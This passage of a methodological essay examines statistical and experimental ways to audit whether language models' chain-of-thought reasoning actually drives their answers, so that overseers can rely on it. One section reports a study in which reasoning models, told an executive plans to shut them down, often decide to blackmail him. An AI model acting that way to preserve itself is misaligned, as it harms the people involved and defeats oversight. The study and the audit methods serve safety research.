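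Clustered standard errors solve the problem by allowing for similarity among runs of the same question. Miller's version for paired data adds up the deviations within each question before squaring them. With equal numbers of runs per question, this is nearly the same as averaging the differences for each question and applying a t-test to the 50 averages. A bootstrap should likewise resample whole questions instead of runs, and Roy and colleagues' data-splitting method should keep all the runs of a question in the same group. With 50 questions, their rule would give only three groups.

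The groups may also be larger than single questions. In DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the simple one. That figure is for different questions about the same passage, although *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing model evaluations, cites it for repeated sampling of one item. Repeated runs of one question can be much more alike. In the DeepSeek-R1 example, the clustered standard error was nearly seven times the simple one.

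Extra questions therefore usually help more than extra runs. With ten runs per request instead of 100, the standard error for DeepSeek-R1 would have been 5.0 points instead of 4.8, with a tenth as many runs. Using the original 5,000 runs on 500 requests, ten runs each, would have reduced it to 1.6. An auditor who uses regression still needs several runs per question, because b has to be estimated from differences between runs of the same question.

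None of this applies if the auditor wants a conclusion about only those 50 questions. Repeated runs of a question are independent, so the auditor can calculate a standard error for each question and combine them.

### Steps that depend on earlier steps

Giving the reasoning a single score treats it as one mediator, but it is a sequence of steps that build on one another. Testing each step separately counts the same influence more than once.

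Suppose a text has two scored steps, a recalled fact and a conclusion. The hint raises the fact's score by 0.4, and each unit of the fact's score raises the conclusion's score by 0.8. The hint also directly raises the conclusion's score by 0.1. Each unit of the fact's score directly adds 10 percentage points to the probability of B, and each unit of the conclusion's score adds 50. In Kundu and colleagues' method, the fact's effect includes its influence through the conclusion, so it is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5 per unit. The fact's indirect effect is therefore 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 points. The conclusion's is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 points, for a total of 25.

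An auditor who ran a separate regression for each step would also estimate 20 points for the fact. The estimate for the conclusion would be about 23 points if both steps had the same amount of unexplained variation. The two estimates would add up to 43 points, although the reasoning mediates only 25.

In this linear example, 4 of the 20 points go straight from the fact to the answer and 16 go through the conclusion. Outside linear models, separating these routes requires the conclusion to be based on the hinted fact while the plain fact directly affects the answer, which never happens in an ordinary run. An experimenter can create this combination with a language model by generating the conclusion after the hinted fact and then replacing the hinted fact with the plain one, though the resulting text may not make sense.

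Kundu and colleagues' method also needs every case to have the same mediators in the same order. Every patient has a weight, but the fifth sentence of one reasoning text may have nothing in common with the fifth sentence of another. The auditor can group sentences by their function, as Macar and colleagues did, or study one text at a time.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach with its AttriCoT method. The method divides the prompt, the reasoning and the answer into units such as sentences, then removes one unit at a time. After each removal, it runs the model over the remaining text and records the log probability of every later unit. A linear regression then estimates how much each unit contributes to each later one. On GSM8K, AttriCoT's scores were up to 15% to 30% better than those of an earlier sentence-masking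 method at predicting how the model's probabilities change when units are removed.

Unlike the regressions used in mediation tests, this one has no spare observations with only one removal per unit. Unless the auditor adds a penalty term, each coefficient is therefore the change caused by one removal. No variation is left over for calculating a standard error. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one may change little, and both will then look unimportant. Wei and colleagues also tried removing random pairs, which can catch some of these cases.

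An auditor also cannot multiply the coefficients along a path to get an indirect effect, because they refer to different changes in the step. The coefficient from the hint to a step measures how much more probable the hint makes that exact wording, while the coefficient from the step to the answer measures how the answer changes when the step is missing. Without the hint, the model might have expressed the same idea in different words, and then the first coefficient would be large even though the hint had changed only the wording.

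Li and colleagues divided the reasoning of three small models into up to six steps, altered one step at a time and measured the effect on each later step. The strongest effects were mostly on the very next step. If this also holds for larger models, much of an early step's effect on the answer will pass through later steps, and a regression that includes all the steps at once will make the early ones look unimportant unless the auditor adds these indirect effects back in.

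## Whether editing the reasoning changes the process being tested

Swapping or editing the reasoning text avoids most of these regression assumptions, but it relies on the assumption that Imai and colleagues call consistency. The model must give the same answer whether it wrote the text itself or an experimenter inserted it.

Inserting text does not by itself change how a language model produces its answer. The model's internal states depend only on the prompt and the tokens so far, so it would answer in the same way if an experimenter pasted in exactly what it would have written. But experimenters usually insert text that the model would not have written, and the model's own next-token probabilities contain the information needed to detect the mismatch. The experiment will underestimate how much the model normally relies on its reasoning if the model then discounts the inserted text, and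 overestimate it if the model gives that text more weight than it would give its own.

### Truncation, mistakes and filler

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set the pattern for later experiments. They collected 100 reasoning texts per question from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, then interfered with the texts in four ways:

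- Truncation. They cut the text after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away.
- Inserted mistakes. Another model rewrote one sentence so that it contained an error, and the tested model continued from there.
- Filler. They replaced the whole text with a row of dots, to see whether having more tokens to process was enough to improve the answer.
- Paraphrase. Another model reworded the text, to see whether the exact wording carried hidden information.

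Filler did not raise accuracy, and paraphrasing hardly changed it. The effect of truncation differed greatly between tasks. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order when mistakes were inserted. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answer less often than it changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model.

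The tested model would have written almost none of these altered texts itself. Lanham and colleagues suspected this was true of the filler, because accuracy fell on some tasks when the rows of dots grew long. Zaman and Srivastava used a single set of three dots for a similar reason, having found that repeated filler gave less reliable measurements. Researchers still use the tests, for instance in *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which compares languages with more and less training data.

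As in the Paris example, a model may also keep its answer because it noticed the inserted mistake and corrected it. Lanham's group counted such cases as signs that the reasoning did not matter. They acknowledged that they had no separate way to observe the model's internal reasoning, so they couldn't check whether this had happened.

### Text the model would not have written

An auditor with access to token probabilities can measure how foreign a text is to a prompt by comparing its probability after that prompt with its probability after the prompt that produced it. Suppose a text written under a hint has 500 tokens, each on average 2% less probable under the plain prompt. The whole text is then about 24,000 times less probable under the plain prompt (0.98⁵⁰⁰). Changing one digit in the model's own text to a digit with a probability of one in 24,000 would reduce that text's probability by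 about the same factor. But the edit is probably easier to detect, because the improbability is concentrated in one token instead of spread across 500. This fits the transplants by Macar and colleagues, in which a model given the plain prompt did not immediately backtrack from reasoning written under a hint.

Models respond differently to their own text than to text written by other models. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had models read answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by the model itself and some by other models. Each of the five models they compared was more certain of the next token when reading its own text. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. They traced part of the gap to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was. Experiments on small models may therefore understate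 how much editing the reasoning changes the process in large ones, although a change in certainty about the next token need not change the final answer.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models for trivial preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which a model gave the same answer across seven rewordings. They then started the model's reply with reasoning in favour of the other option. Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted reasoning 48.6% of the time. When asked whether any of the text had been inserted, it correctly said yes in about 35% of these cases, and it never said yes about text it had written. In about a quarter of all cases, it moved away from the inserted text but said the text was its own. Asking the model is therefore a poor way to check whether it treated the text as its own.

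An answer that departs from the inserted text doesn't prove that the model detected the insertion either. The question was still in the prompt, and a model that prefers indie games may return to them because the question directly affects its answer. An auditor who sees only the answers cannot distinguish a weak second link from a reaction to foreign text.

One precaution is to discard edits to which the model gives too low a probability. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) screened their corrupted steps by perplexity, which is the inverse of the typical probability the model gives to each token. For school mathematics problems, they accepted edits that raised perplexity by a factor of up to 1.5. This limit is loose because perplexity is an average. Over 100 tokens, a factor of 1.5 per token multiplies to about 4 ×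 10¹⁷, so an edit containing one extremely improbable number could pass.

On a set of logic problems, corrupting a step in Gemma-2-9B's reasoning increased the model's margin in favour of the right answer by about half. Ye and colleagues conclude that the reasoning was a rationalisation with no causal role, but such a large change means the text did affect the margin. They also deleted every step after the corrupted one, so the shorter text may explain some of the change.

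### Changing a digit in a sum

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, provide the most detailed evidence that an edit can change the process it is meant to measure. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as it added pairs of three-digit numbers. The model's own reasoning varied in layout, so they put 256 additions into one template. For 111 + 435, the central part reads:

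111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

The template then states the sum twice more before the answer. In the first experiment, the researchers changed a digit in one number and recorded what the model wrote next. For example, if they change the second 511 to 611, a model that relies on that number should write 641 instead of 541. Across five steps, the model gave the result implied by the edit an average of 39.3% of the time. For the step from 511 to 541, it did so 21.1% of the time. Even when the model just had to copy the finished sum, it copied the edited number only about half the time.

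In the second experiment, the model continued freely after the edit. Two people labelled 60 of these continuations:

- In 73.3%, the model pointed out the error and corrected it.
- In 13.3%, it carried the error through its working, then stated the right sum anyway.
- In 10.0%, it added an extra step that brought the working back to the right sum.
- In 3.3%, it followed the error to a wrong sum.

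The 60 continuations came from five additions, so they contain less information than 60 independent runs would. A language model that labelled all 3,072 continuations put the rate of explicit correction at 66.6%.

The final answer changed only in the last group. By Lanham and colleagues' standard, the model would therefore seem to ignore its reasoning in nearly 97% of the labelled runs, although in most of them it had read the text and found the error. Kang and colleagues add that an explicit correction is ambiguous, because the model may be checking its working, or it may already have the right sum and be removing whatever conflicts with it.

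They next looked for where in the model the reaction occurs. Activation patching copies the internal state at chosen tokens and a chosen layer from one run into another, leaving the text unchanged. For the step from 511 to 541, they took the state from a run in which the other number was correct. When they inserted it anywhere from layer 5 to layer 19, the model mostly gave the result implied by the new number. At earlier or later layers, it mostly gave the original result. They infer that the early layers check a number against the rest of the text. A state patched in after this check carries no sign of an error, so the model uses the new number unless it has already computed the next one.

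The last experiment concerned attention, which determines how much the computation at each token draws on each earlier token. They recorded attention patterns from 20 other, unedited additions, then forced the model to use those patterns while it processed edited text. The step from 511 to 541 followed the edit 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% without forced patterns. (The match with the correction rate is a coincidence.) Forcing a pattern might have disrupted the model in some other way, so they also forced patterns recorded from edited runs, and the rate was 14.7%. The rise therefore came from the unedited patterns, which kept the model from shifting its attention away from the edited number.

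Kang's group conclude that a step can be part of the computation in an ordinary run but lose that role when an experimenter edits it. The evidence is strong for this one step. Forcing normal attention patterns generally raised the rate at other steps too, but at the first addition the model often produced random numbers, and for one copy of the final sum both kinds of forced pattern lowered the rate. Forcing attention is also an intervention, so the model may not rely on the number 73.3% of the time in ordinary use.

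A result in their appendix suggests a narrower problem, which auditors can partly avoid. The number 511 appears twice in the text. Editing only the first copy changed the next sum 9.4% of the time, and editing only the second changed it 21.1% of the time, but editing both changed it every time. Editing only the last copy of the final sum never changed the answer, but editing both copies changed it 99.2% of the time. When both copies of 511 were edited, the model followed the edit even though 111 + 400 = 611 is wrong, so it seems to have reacted mainly to whether the copies disagreed. An auditor who edits a reasoning text should therefore change every statement of the same fact. Replacing the whole text avoids contradictions between copies, though the new text may still contradict the prompt.

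Redundancy can hide a step's influence even without a contradiction. Zhao, Sun and colleagues point out that a model may work out a result and then verify it. If either passage is enough to produce the right answer, corrupting one changes nothing. They therefore test each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with them corrupted, and average the size of the two effects. If either passage alone guarantees the answer and the model fails when both are corrupted, the effects of the second passage are 0 and 1, which gives a score of 0.5. On hard competition mathematics problems, the average score for one Qwen-2.5 model was about 0.03. But they corrupted steps by adding small random amounts to the numbers, the kind of edit that led GPT-OSS-20B to shift its attention, so low scores may partly reflect the method.

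### Editing text and patching activations

If models can detect text edits, researchers might do better to change the internal states instead. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared the two methods on the same items. They gave Qwen3 models lists of facts about made-up words and asked questions that required two to six lookups in sequence. The model had to state the result of each lookup before moving to the next. For every step, they built an alternative version of the facts that led to a different word, and so to a different, predictable final answer.

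They then copied the internal states for the alternative word into the original run, at the tokens where the model had stated the step. They counted a step as causally used only if the model then gave the predicted answer, whereas earlier patching studies had measured how far performance fell. Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer in 76.9% of 851 interventions at layer 8. Patching the same states into a random position produced that answer about 11% of the time, and patching them in after the model had answered never did.

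When they edited the word in the text instead, the model gave the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. On 111 items only the text edit worked, and on 14 only the patch did. If the methods were equally effective, these items should split about evenly, but the observed split is about 8.7 standard errors from that. Several items come from the same question, but even if all the steps in a question behaved identically, the difference would still be about four standard errors from zero.

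The gap was 20.2 percentage points for questions with two lookups and 6.6 for those with six. Qwen3-4B's patching rate stayed between 75% and 79% whatever the number of lookups. Qwen3-1.7B's fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six, while its text-editing rate stayed 9 to 19 points higher than its patching rate. The longer questions seem to make the smaller model rely less on what it has written. But its figures describe only questions it could solve, because the researchers kept only the 120 of its 250 runs that gave a correct answer in the right format.

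Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its reasoning, and that auditors should treat such scores as upper bounds. Kang and colleagues found the opposite. Two differences between the experiments help explain the disagreement.

One difference is the task. GPT-OSS-20B can add three-digit numbers without writing out the steps, so it had another way to reach the answer, and the second copy of the edited number in its text was a sign that something was wrong. The lookup task used made-up words, so a model could not recall the facts from training. The model stated each result once and started the next lookup from it. The edited word also appeared in the list of facts, so the next lookup still worked, and following the edit was the easiest way to continue.

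The researchers also differed in what they compared the text edits with. Forcing the normal attention pattern makes an edit more effective because it stops the model from reacting to the edit. Patching one layer is less effective than a text edit because the original word stays in the text, and the model can still draw on it through the layers below the patch. Neither comparison directly shows what happens in an ordinary run.

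The patching figure may be too low for another reason. As a check, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched the underlying fact in the prompt. The right answer depends on that fact by design, but the model's answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time. If patching a stated step fails equally often, the true share of steps in use is nearer 76.9/0.83, or 93%, which is higher than the text-editing figure. This correction is rough, because patching the prompt makes the model write the whole text again, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. But it still casts doubt on the claim that text-editing scores are upper bounds.

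### Corrections and counterfactual edits

The effect of an edit may also depend on whether it makes the reasoning better or worse. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which a fixed rule turns the model's intermediate work into a decision. In one task, the model fills in a grading checklist for a chemistry answer, and the grade is the weighted sum of the items, so changing an item implies exactly one new grade. The other tasks were checking claims, checking statements against tables and predicting the output of short programs.

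The researchers corrected a model's intermediate work when it was wrong and introduced an error when it was right, which they call a counterfactual edit. Across 12 models, decisions followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections, most clearly in the grading and table tasks. The researchers conclude that models are easier to disrupt than to correct.

However, the comparison uses different questions for the two kinds of edit. Only questions that the model got wrong can be corrected, and these are probably harder, so the model may find it harder to apply the rule to the corrected work. Making both kinds of edit on the same question would separate the effect of the edit's direction from the effect of the question's difficulty. Audits with a misleading hint involve similar edits. Placing the hinted reasoning after the plain prompt resembles a counterfactual edit, while placing the plain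 reasoning after the hinted prompt resembles a correction. If models respond differently to the two, that is another reason for the indirect effect to depend on which prompt the auditor holds fixed.

Somov and colleagues also report that models are less faithful to edited work than to their own. Their main measure compares how often a decision matches the model's own work with how often it matches both before and after an edit. The second figure can never exceed the first, and a model that makes random errors in applying the rule will show a gap even if editing has no effect on it. If decisions match 70% of the time in each condition, independently, they match in both only 49% of the time. Their results allow a fairer comparison, between the match before an edit and the match after it. Averaged over the 12 models, these rates are:

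| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | 63% | 58% |
| Checking claims | 70% | 55% |
| Checking tables | 29% | 48% |
| Predicting program output | 46% | 30% |

The match falls only slightly for grading and improves for tables. The clearest failure is in predicting program output, where the largest model's answers matched its own work 74% of the time but edited work only 17%. The model could work out the output from the program itself without relying on the written work, just as GPT-OSS-20B could with addition.

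When the researchers let a model pass its intermediate work to a tool that applied the rule, the gap nearly disappeared in most cases. This suggests that some models had trouble with the calculation, but the tool also replaces the process being tested, because the model now only has to copy its work. Warning the model that someone might have edited its work helped little. With the strongest warning, Qwen-3 8B's rate of matching both before and after an edit rose from 52% to 63% for grading but fell from 31% to 21% for checking claims.

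### Letting the model write the replacement

Resampling is the main alternative to inserting foreign text. The experimenter cuts the reasoning just before a chosen sentence, lets the model continue many times, and compares runs in which the next sentence differs in meaning from the original with runs in which it doesn't. The model writes every replacement itself, after the same prompt and earlier text. Macar and colleagues call such a change "on-policy" and text that the model would not plausibly have written at that point "off-policy".

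They tested this in a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Reasoning models often decide to blackmail the executive. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some by hand, took some from another model's reasoning and some from the same model in another context, and generated the rest by resampling. Sentences from the first three sources hardly changed the rate of blackmail, while some resampled sentences eliminated it.

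The researchers also examined the text immediately after each insertion. The table gives the share of insertions that produced no reaction from the model in the blackmail scenario, a similar whistleblowing scenario, and mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
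| Same model, another context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the first two columns, models ignored resampled sentences least often. In mathematics they ignored them most often, although resampled sentences had a slightly larger effect on average. Off-policy text is therefore not always weaker. Low probability also doesn't fully explain the differences, because sentences an AI agent wrote with access to the model's token probabilities still had less effect than resampled ones. Resampled sentences also fit their context better. For example, "However, that's speculative" responds to a particular plan, while "But I'm not sure" could go anywhere.

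A model may express a removed idea again later. Macar's group therefore resamples repeatedly and measures a sentence's importance only in runs where its idea never returns. By this measure, statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on blackmail, while sentences that planned the blackmail had a much larger effect. But selecting runs by what the model wrote later can exaggerate a sentence's importance, because a run that never mentions a blackmail plan again is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever the original sentence's effect. This objection applies less to the self-preservation finding, since the selection would tend to create an effect where there was none.

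Resampling estimates the second link, from reasoning to answer, under a single prompt. It can't pair the plain prompt with hinted reasoning, as a text swap requires. In the earlier example, the model would produce the hinted text 24,000 times less often under the plain prompt than under the hinted one. Sampling until the model wrote it unaided would take a very long time, and inserting it would be off-policy again.

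Resampling also can't test a step that the model always writes. If every run of a question contains the same calculation, the auditor has no runs without it to compare. Macar's group needed variation in their study of job applicants, so they kept only eight prompts on which the model's decisions varied. The method also takes a lot of compute, with 100 continuations per sentence in the blackmail study, and it doesn't show how the model works internally.

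### A precise estimate of the wrong effect

A text swap correctly measures Pearl's indirect effect, including any tendency of the model to rely less on unfamiliar text. But an auditor would be wrong to take the result as a measure of how much the reasoning matters in ordinary runs, where the model always works from text it generated for the same prompt.

If the hinted reasoning normally adds 25 points to the probability of B, but the model ignores inserted text in 60% of swaps, the swap will show an effect of 10 points. With 40 questions and a standard error of 2 points, the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 14. With 4,000 questions, it runs from 9.6 to 10.4. Both intervals have the right width for the effect of swapping, but they exclude the 25 points the auditor wanted to measure.

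The opposite error falsely reassures the auditor. Suppose the reasoning normally has no effect on the answer, but the model gives inserted text extra weight, which adds 4 points to the measured effect. A paired test at the 5% level with a standard error of 2 points will be significant 52% of the time, or 98% of the time with four times as many questions. The Sobel test and the joint significance test have the same problem if the auditor estimates the second link from edited text.

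As a control that can detect some of this, the auditor can insert reasoning that the model wrote under a hint for a different option, C. This reasoning should be about as foreign to the plain prompt as reasoning written under a hint for B. If it also makes B more likely, the insertion itself is probably affecting the answer. But the control cannot show how often the model disregards inserted text, because the answer would also stay the same if the text never mattered. Changing the test statistic cannot separate these cases, so the auditor needs a different intervention, such as resampling or patching.

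## Whether an audit should test for any mediation or for full mediation

The null hypothesis in the tests so far is that the reasoning mediates none of the hint's effect on the answer, so a model passes once the auditor shows that its reasoning mediates some of that effect. An overseer who reads the reasoning to learn what drives a model's decisions also needs to know how much of the effect bypasses the reasoning.

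### What each error costs

When the null is "no mediation", a test that rejects too often passes too many models whose reasoning doesn't mediate the answer. Suppose a regulator audits 200 models, and in 100 of them the reasoning carries none of the hint's effect. A test with a 5% error rate that detects 80% of real indirect effects will correctly pass 80 models and wrongly pass five, so about 6% of the passes are false. If the error rate is 21%, which Zhang's adjusted test can reach when one link is weak, about 21% of the passes are false.

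A conservative test tends to miss real mediation. Suppose 100 of 200 models have a real indirect effect, and the test passes 50 of them and none of the other 100. Every pass is then correct, but 50 of the 150 models that fail do use their reasoning. This misleads only people who take a failure as proof that the reasoning doesn't affect the answer.

Suppose an auditor takes full mediation, meaning no direct effect, as the null hypothesis and passes every model for which the test fails to reject it. A test with low power then gives false reassurance, because it misses direct effects. Baron and Kenny's procedure has this flaw, since mediation counts as "full" whenever the direct effect is not significant.

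### Why some mediation is too little

Suppose a hint raises the probability that the model answers B by 40 percentage points, 4 through the reasoning and 36 directly. If the indirect effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, an audit of 2,000 questions will estimate it with a standard error of 0.45 points. The model will pass any reasonable test for mediation, although nine tenths of the hint's effect is direct.

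Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) show in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that a monitor can't work if the reasoning and the output have zero mutual information. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They also show that having some is not enough. One reason is that the monitor may fail to extract the information that the text contains. Across repeated runs of one prompt, mutual information between the text and the answer means that the text affects the answer, because nothing else connects the two. A nonzero second link is therefore necessary for monitoring to work, but not sufficient.

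### Four causal structures

An early attempt to test for full mediation comes from Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* They asked whether the reasoning affects the answer when the instruction stays the same, and whether the instruction affects the answer when the reasoning stays the same. The two results place a model in one of four structures for a given task:

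- In a causal chain, the instruction affects the answer only through the reasoning.
- With a common cause, the instruction affects both the reasoning and the answer, but the reasoning does not affect the answer.
- With full connection, the reasoning affects the answer and the instruction also affects it directly.
- In isolation, neither the instruction nor the reasoning affects the answer.

Bao and colleagues regard the causal chain, which is full mediation, as the ideal. They did not test its first link, from instruction to reasoning.

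To test the effect of the reasoning, they replaced the model's reasoning with a correct solution, where the dataset had one, or with a corrupted version of what the model wrote. They corrupted the reasoning by replacing the numbers with random digits for math problems and by negating the last third of the statements for logic problems. To test the effect of the instruction, they had GPT-4 reword it or added a sentence such as "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong answer. This biased instruction is very similar to the professor's hint.

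They used McNemar's test to assess each change in accuracy. Its exact version is the sign test described earlier, applied to the questions where the model's answer changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

The table gives the results for a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, with changes in percentage points. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.01.

| | Addition | Multiplication | GSM8K | ProofWriter | FOLIO | LogiQA |
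|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the model's own reasoning | 78.2% | 45.4% | 74.2% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| Correct reasoning | −1.4 | +18.4* | +25.8* | +25.7* | – | – |
| Corrupted reasoning | −1.8 | −45.4* | −72.4* | −9.3* | −9.3* | −4.0* |
| Reworded instruction, own reasoning | −25.0* | +3.4 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Biased instruction, own reasoning | −55.4* | −4.2 | +0.4 | −1.7* | −2.5 | −4.7* |
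| Reworded instruction, correct reasoning | −25.8* | +0.6 | 0.0 | −17.0* | – | – |
| Biased instruction, correct reasoning | −57.0* | −15.4* | 0.0 | −13.2* | – | – |
| Verdict | Common cause | Full connection | Causal chain | Full connection | Causal chain | Full connection |

On addition problems, GPT-3.5 gave almost as many right answers when given a corrupted chain of thought as when given its own, but a biased instruction cut its accuracy to 23%. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, a corrupted chain of thought almost eliminated right answers, and a biased instruction made no real difference.

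Bao and colleagues also found that worked examples in the prompt strengthened the causal structure, while fine-tuning on examples and training on human feedback weakened it. Larger models did not necessarily have a stronger structure.

### A verdict that depends on sample size

A test can support a causal chain only if the instruction's direct effect is not significant. The biased instruction cut accuracy by 2.5 points on FOLIO's 204 questions, which was not significant, and by only 1.7 points on ProofWriter's 600 questions, which was.

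The FOLIO result could not have been significant at the 1% level. A fall of 2.5 points is a net loss of five correct answers. Even if no other answers changed, the exact test would give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. The p-value can fall below 0.01 only if at least eight answers change in the same direction. Eight questions are 3.9% of FOLIO but only 1.3% of ProofWriter.

Bao and colleagues also ran fewer tests on FOLIO. It had no correct solutions to insert, so they tested the instruction's effect only with the model's own reasoning. On ProofWriter, they ran the same two tests and two more with correct reasoning, which found much larger direct effects of 17.0 and 13.2 points. The verdict of full connection for ProofWriter therefore doesn't depend on the 1.7-point result. The experiments don't show whether the extra tests would have found similar effects on FOLIO.

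A developer could most easily get a verdict of full mediation from this procedure by running a small audit. With seven questions, no direct effect could be significant at the 1% level, so the developer would only have to show that the reasoning affects the answer, perhaps with a separate, larger experiment.

Very large audits have the opposite problem. Almost any change to a prompt has some direct effect on the answer, even if it is only a fraction of a point. The standard error shrinks as the number of questions grows, so a large enough audit will find that effect statistically significant. A model would then fail a test of whether the direct effect is exactly zero, even if its reasoning carried nearly all of the hint's influence.

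### Testing for a small direct effect

The auditor can avoid both problems by deciding how large a direct effect is tolerable and requiring evidence that the true effect is smaller. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. Write δ for the tolerated margin. The null hypothesis is that at least one of these is true:

a = 0, or b = 0, or c′ ≤ −δ, or c′ ≥ δ

The auditor runs each of the four tests at the 5% level and claims full mediation, within the margin δ, only if all four reject their null hypotheses. By the intersection-union principle, the chance of wrongly claiming full mediation is at most 5%. The last two tests are one-sided, and both reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the direct effect lies between −δ and δ.

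Suppose the overseer will tolerate a direct effect of up to 5 points, and an audit of 200 questions gives these results:

- The first link is 10 standard errors from zero, with a p-value far below 0.001.
- The second link is 3 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of 0.003.
- The direct effect is 2 points, with a standard deviation of 20 points across questions and so a standard error of 1.41.

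The estimate is 2.12 standard errors below the upper margin (p = 0.017) and 4.95 standard errors above the lower margin, which gives a much smaller p-value. The largest of the four p-values is 0.017, so the auditor can claim full mediation to within 5 points.

The next table shows what happens to the two approaches when audits of different sizes all estimate the direct effect at 2 points.

| Questions | 90% interval for the direct effect | p-value, null of no direct effect | p-value, null of at least 5 points either way |
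|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −2.7 to 6.7 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| 200 | −0.3 to 4.3 | 0.16 | 0.017 |
| 2,000 | 1.3 to 2.7 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

Under the approach of Bao and colleagues, the model would pass with 50 questions and fail with 2,000. The equivalence test would give the opposite results, because only the larger sample rules out a direct effect of more than 5 points.

This test would probably have given different results for the two causal chains in GPT-3.5. Suppose that on FOLIO the biased instruction turned ten right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, matching the observed net change of five. The 90% interval for the change in accuracy would run from −5.6 to 0.7 points, so the model would fail with a margin of 5 points. On GSM8K, suppose six answers became right and four became wrong. The interval would run from −0.6 to 1.4 points, well within the margin, so the model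 would pass.

### Choosing the direct effect and the margin

If the auditor can swap texts, a paired test of the indirect effect can replace the separate tests of a and b. It also rules out cases where the hint changes one part of the text and the answer depends on a different part.

An auditor can measure the hint's direct effect with either the plain reasoning or the hinted reasoning held fixed. In the swap example where the hint and the reasoning interacted, the direct effect was 20 points with the plain reasoning and 55 points with the hinted reasoning. The second is more relevant because an overseer reads reasoning that the model wrote with the hint present. Pearl showed that this direct effect and the indirect effect under the plain prompt add up to the total effect. So if this direct effect is within 5 points of zero, the hinted reasoning reproduces the hint's total effect to within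 5 points even when the hint is absent. A cautious auditor can require both direct effects to be within the margin, which adds two more one-sided tests but does not make any of them stricter.

A fixed margin can be too wide when the hint has little effect. If the total effect is 6 points, a direct effect of 4.9 points would fall within the margin even though it is more than 80% of the total. The auditor could instead require the direct effect to be less than, say, a fifth of the total. The ratio of the two estimates is unstable, so the auditor can subtract a fifth of the total effect from the direct effect on each question and test whether the average is below zero. To rule out a large negative direct effect, the auditor can also add a fifth of the total to the direct effect and test whether the average is above zero. These tests make sense only if the hint raises the probability of B overall.

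The auditor should also fix the margin before seeing the results, since almost any model will pass with a wide enough margin.

Regression is a poor basis for the equivalence test, because random errors in the reasoning scores create a false direct effect. In the earlier example, this effect was 12.5 points, so the model would fail a test with a 5-point margin, and more runs would make the failure more certain. Text swaps avoid this problem, but they can overestimate or underestimate the direct effect. If the model discounts inserted reasoning, the direct effect with the hinted reasoning held fixed looks too large, and a model whose true direct effect is within the margin may fail. If the model gives inserted reasoning extra weight, that direct effect can look too small, and a model whose true direct effect exceeds the margin may pass.

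### How many questions the test needs

Suppose the true direct effect is zero and its measured value has a standard deviation of s across questions. For an 80% chance that the interval falls within the margin, the number of questions must be about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × s² / δ²

The 1.645 is the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The 1.282 allows a 10% chance of failing the test at each margin, or 20% in total. With s = 20 and δ = 5, n is about 137.

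The audit needs more questions if the true direct effect is small but not zero, because less room remains between it and the margin. With the same standard deviation, the approximate numbers for an 80% chance of passing are:

| True direct effect | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 137 | 35 |
| 2 points | 275 | 41 |
| 4 points | 2,470 | 69 |

Showing some mediation is much easier than showing full mediation. If the indirect effect is 15 points with a standard deviation of 20, a paired test needs only about 16 questions for 80% power. The test of the direct effect therefore determines how many questions the audit needs.

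### Bypasses that cancel out

The equivalence test still tests an average effect, and direct effects can cancel out across questions just as indirect ones can. If a hint directly adds 20 percentage points to the probability of B on half the questions and subtracts 20 on the other half, a large audit will pass the model even though the hint bypassed the reasoning on every question.

The multiplication results from Bao and colleagues contain a milder case. With the model's own reasoning held fixed, the biased instruction reduced the number of right answers by 21 out of 500, which was not significant at the 1% level. McNemar's test gives that result only if at least 60 or so answers changed between right and wrong, so many of the changes must have cancelled out. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so random sampling is unlikely to explain many of these changes. The instruction therefore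 seems to have directly affected at least 12% of the answers, three times the net change in accuracy.

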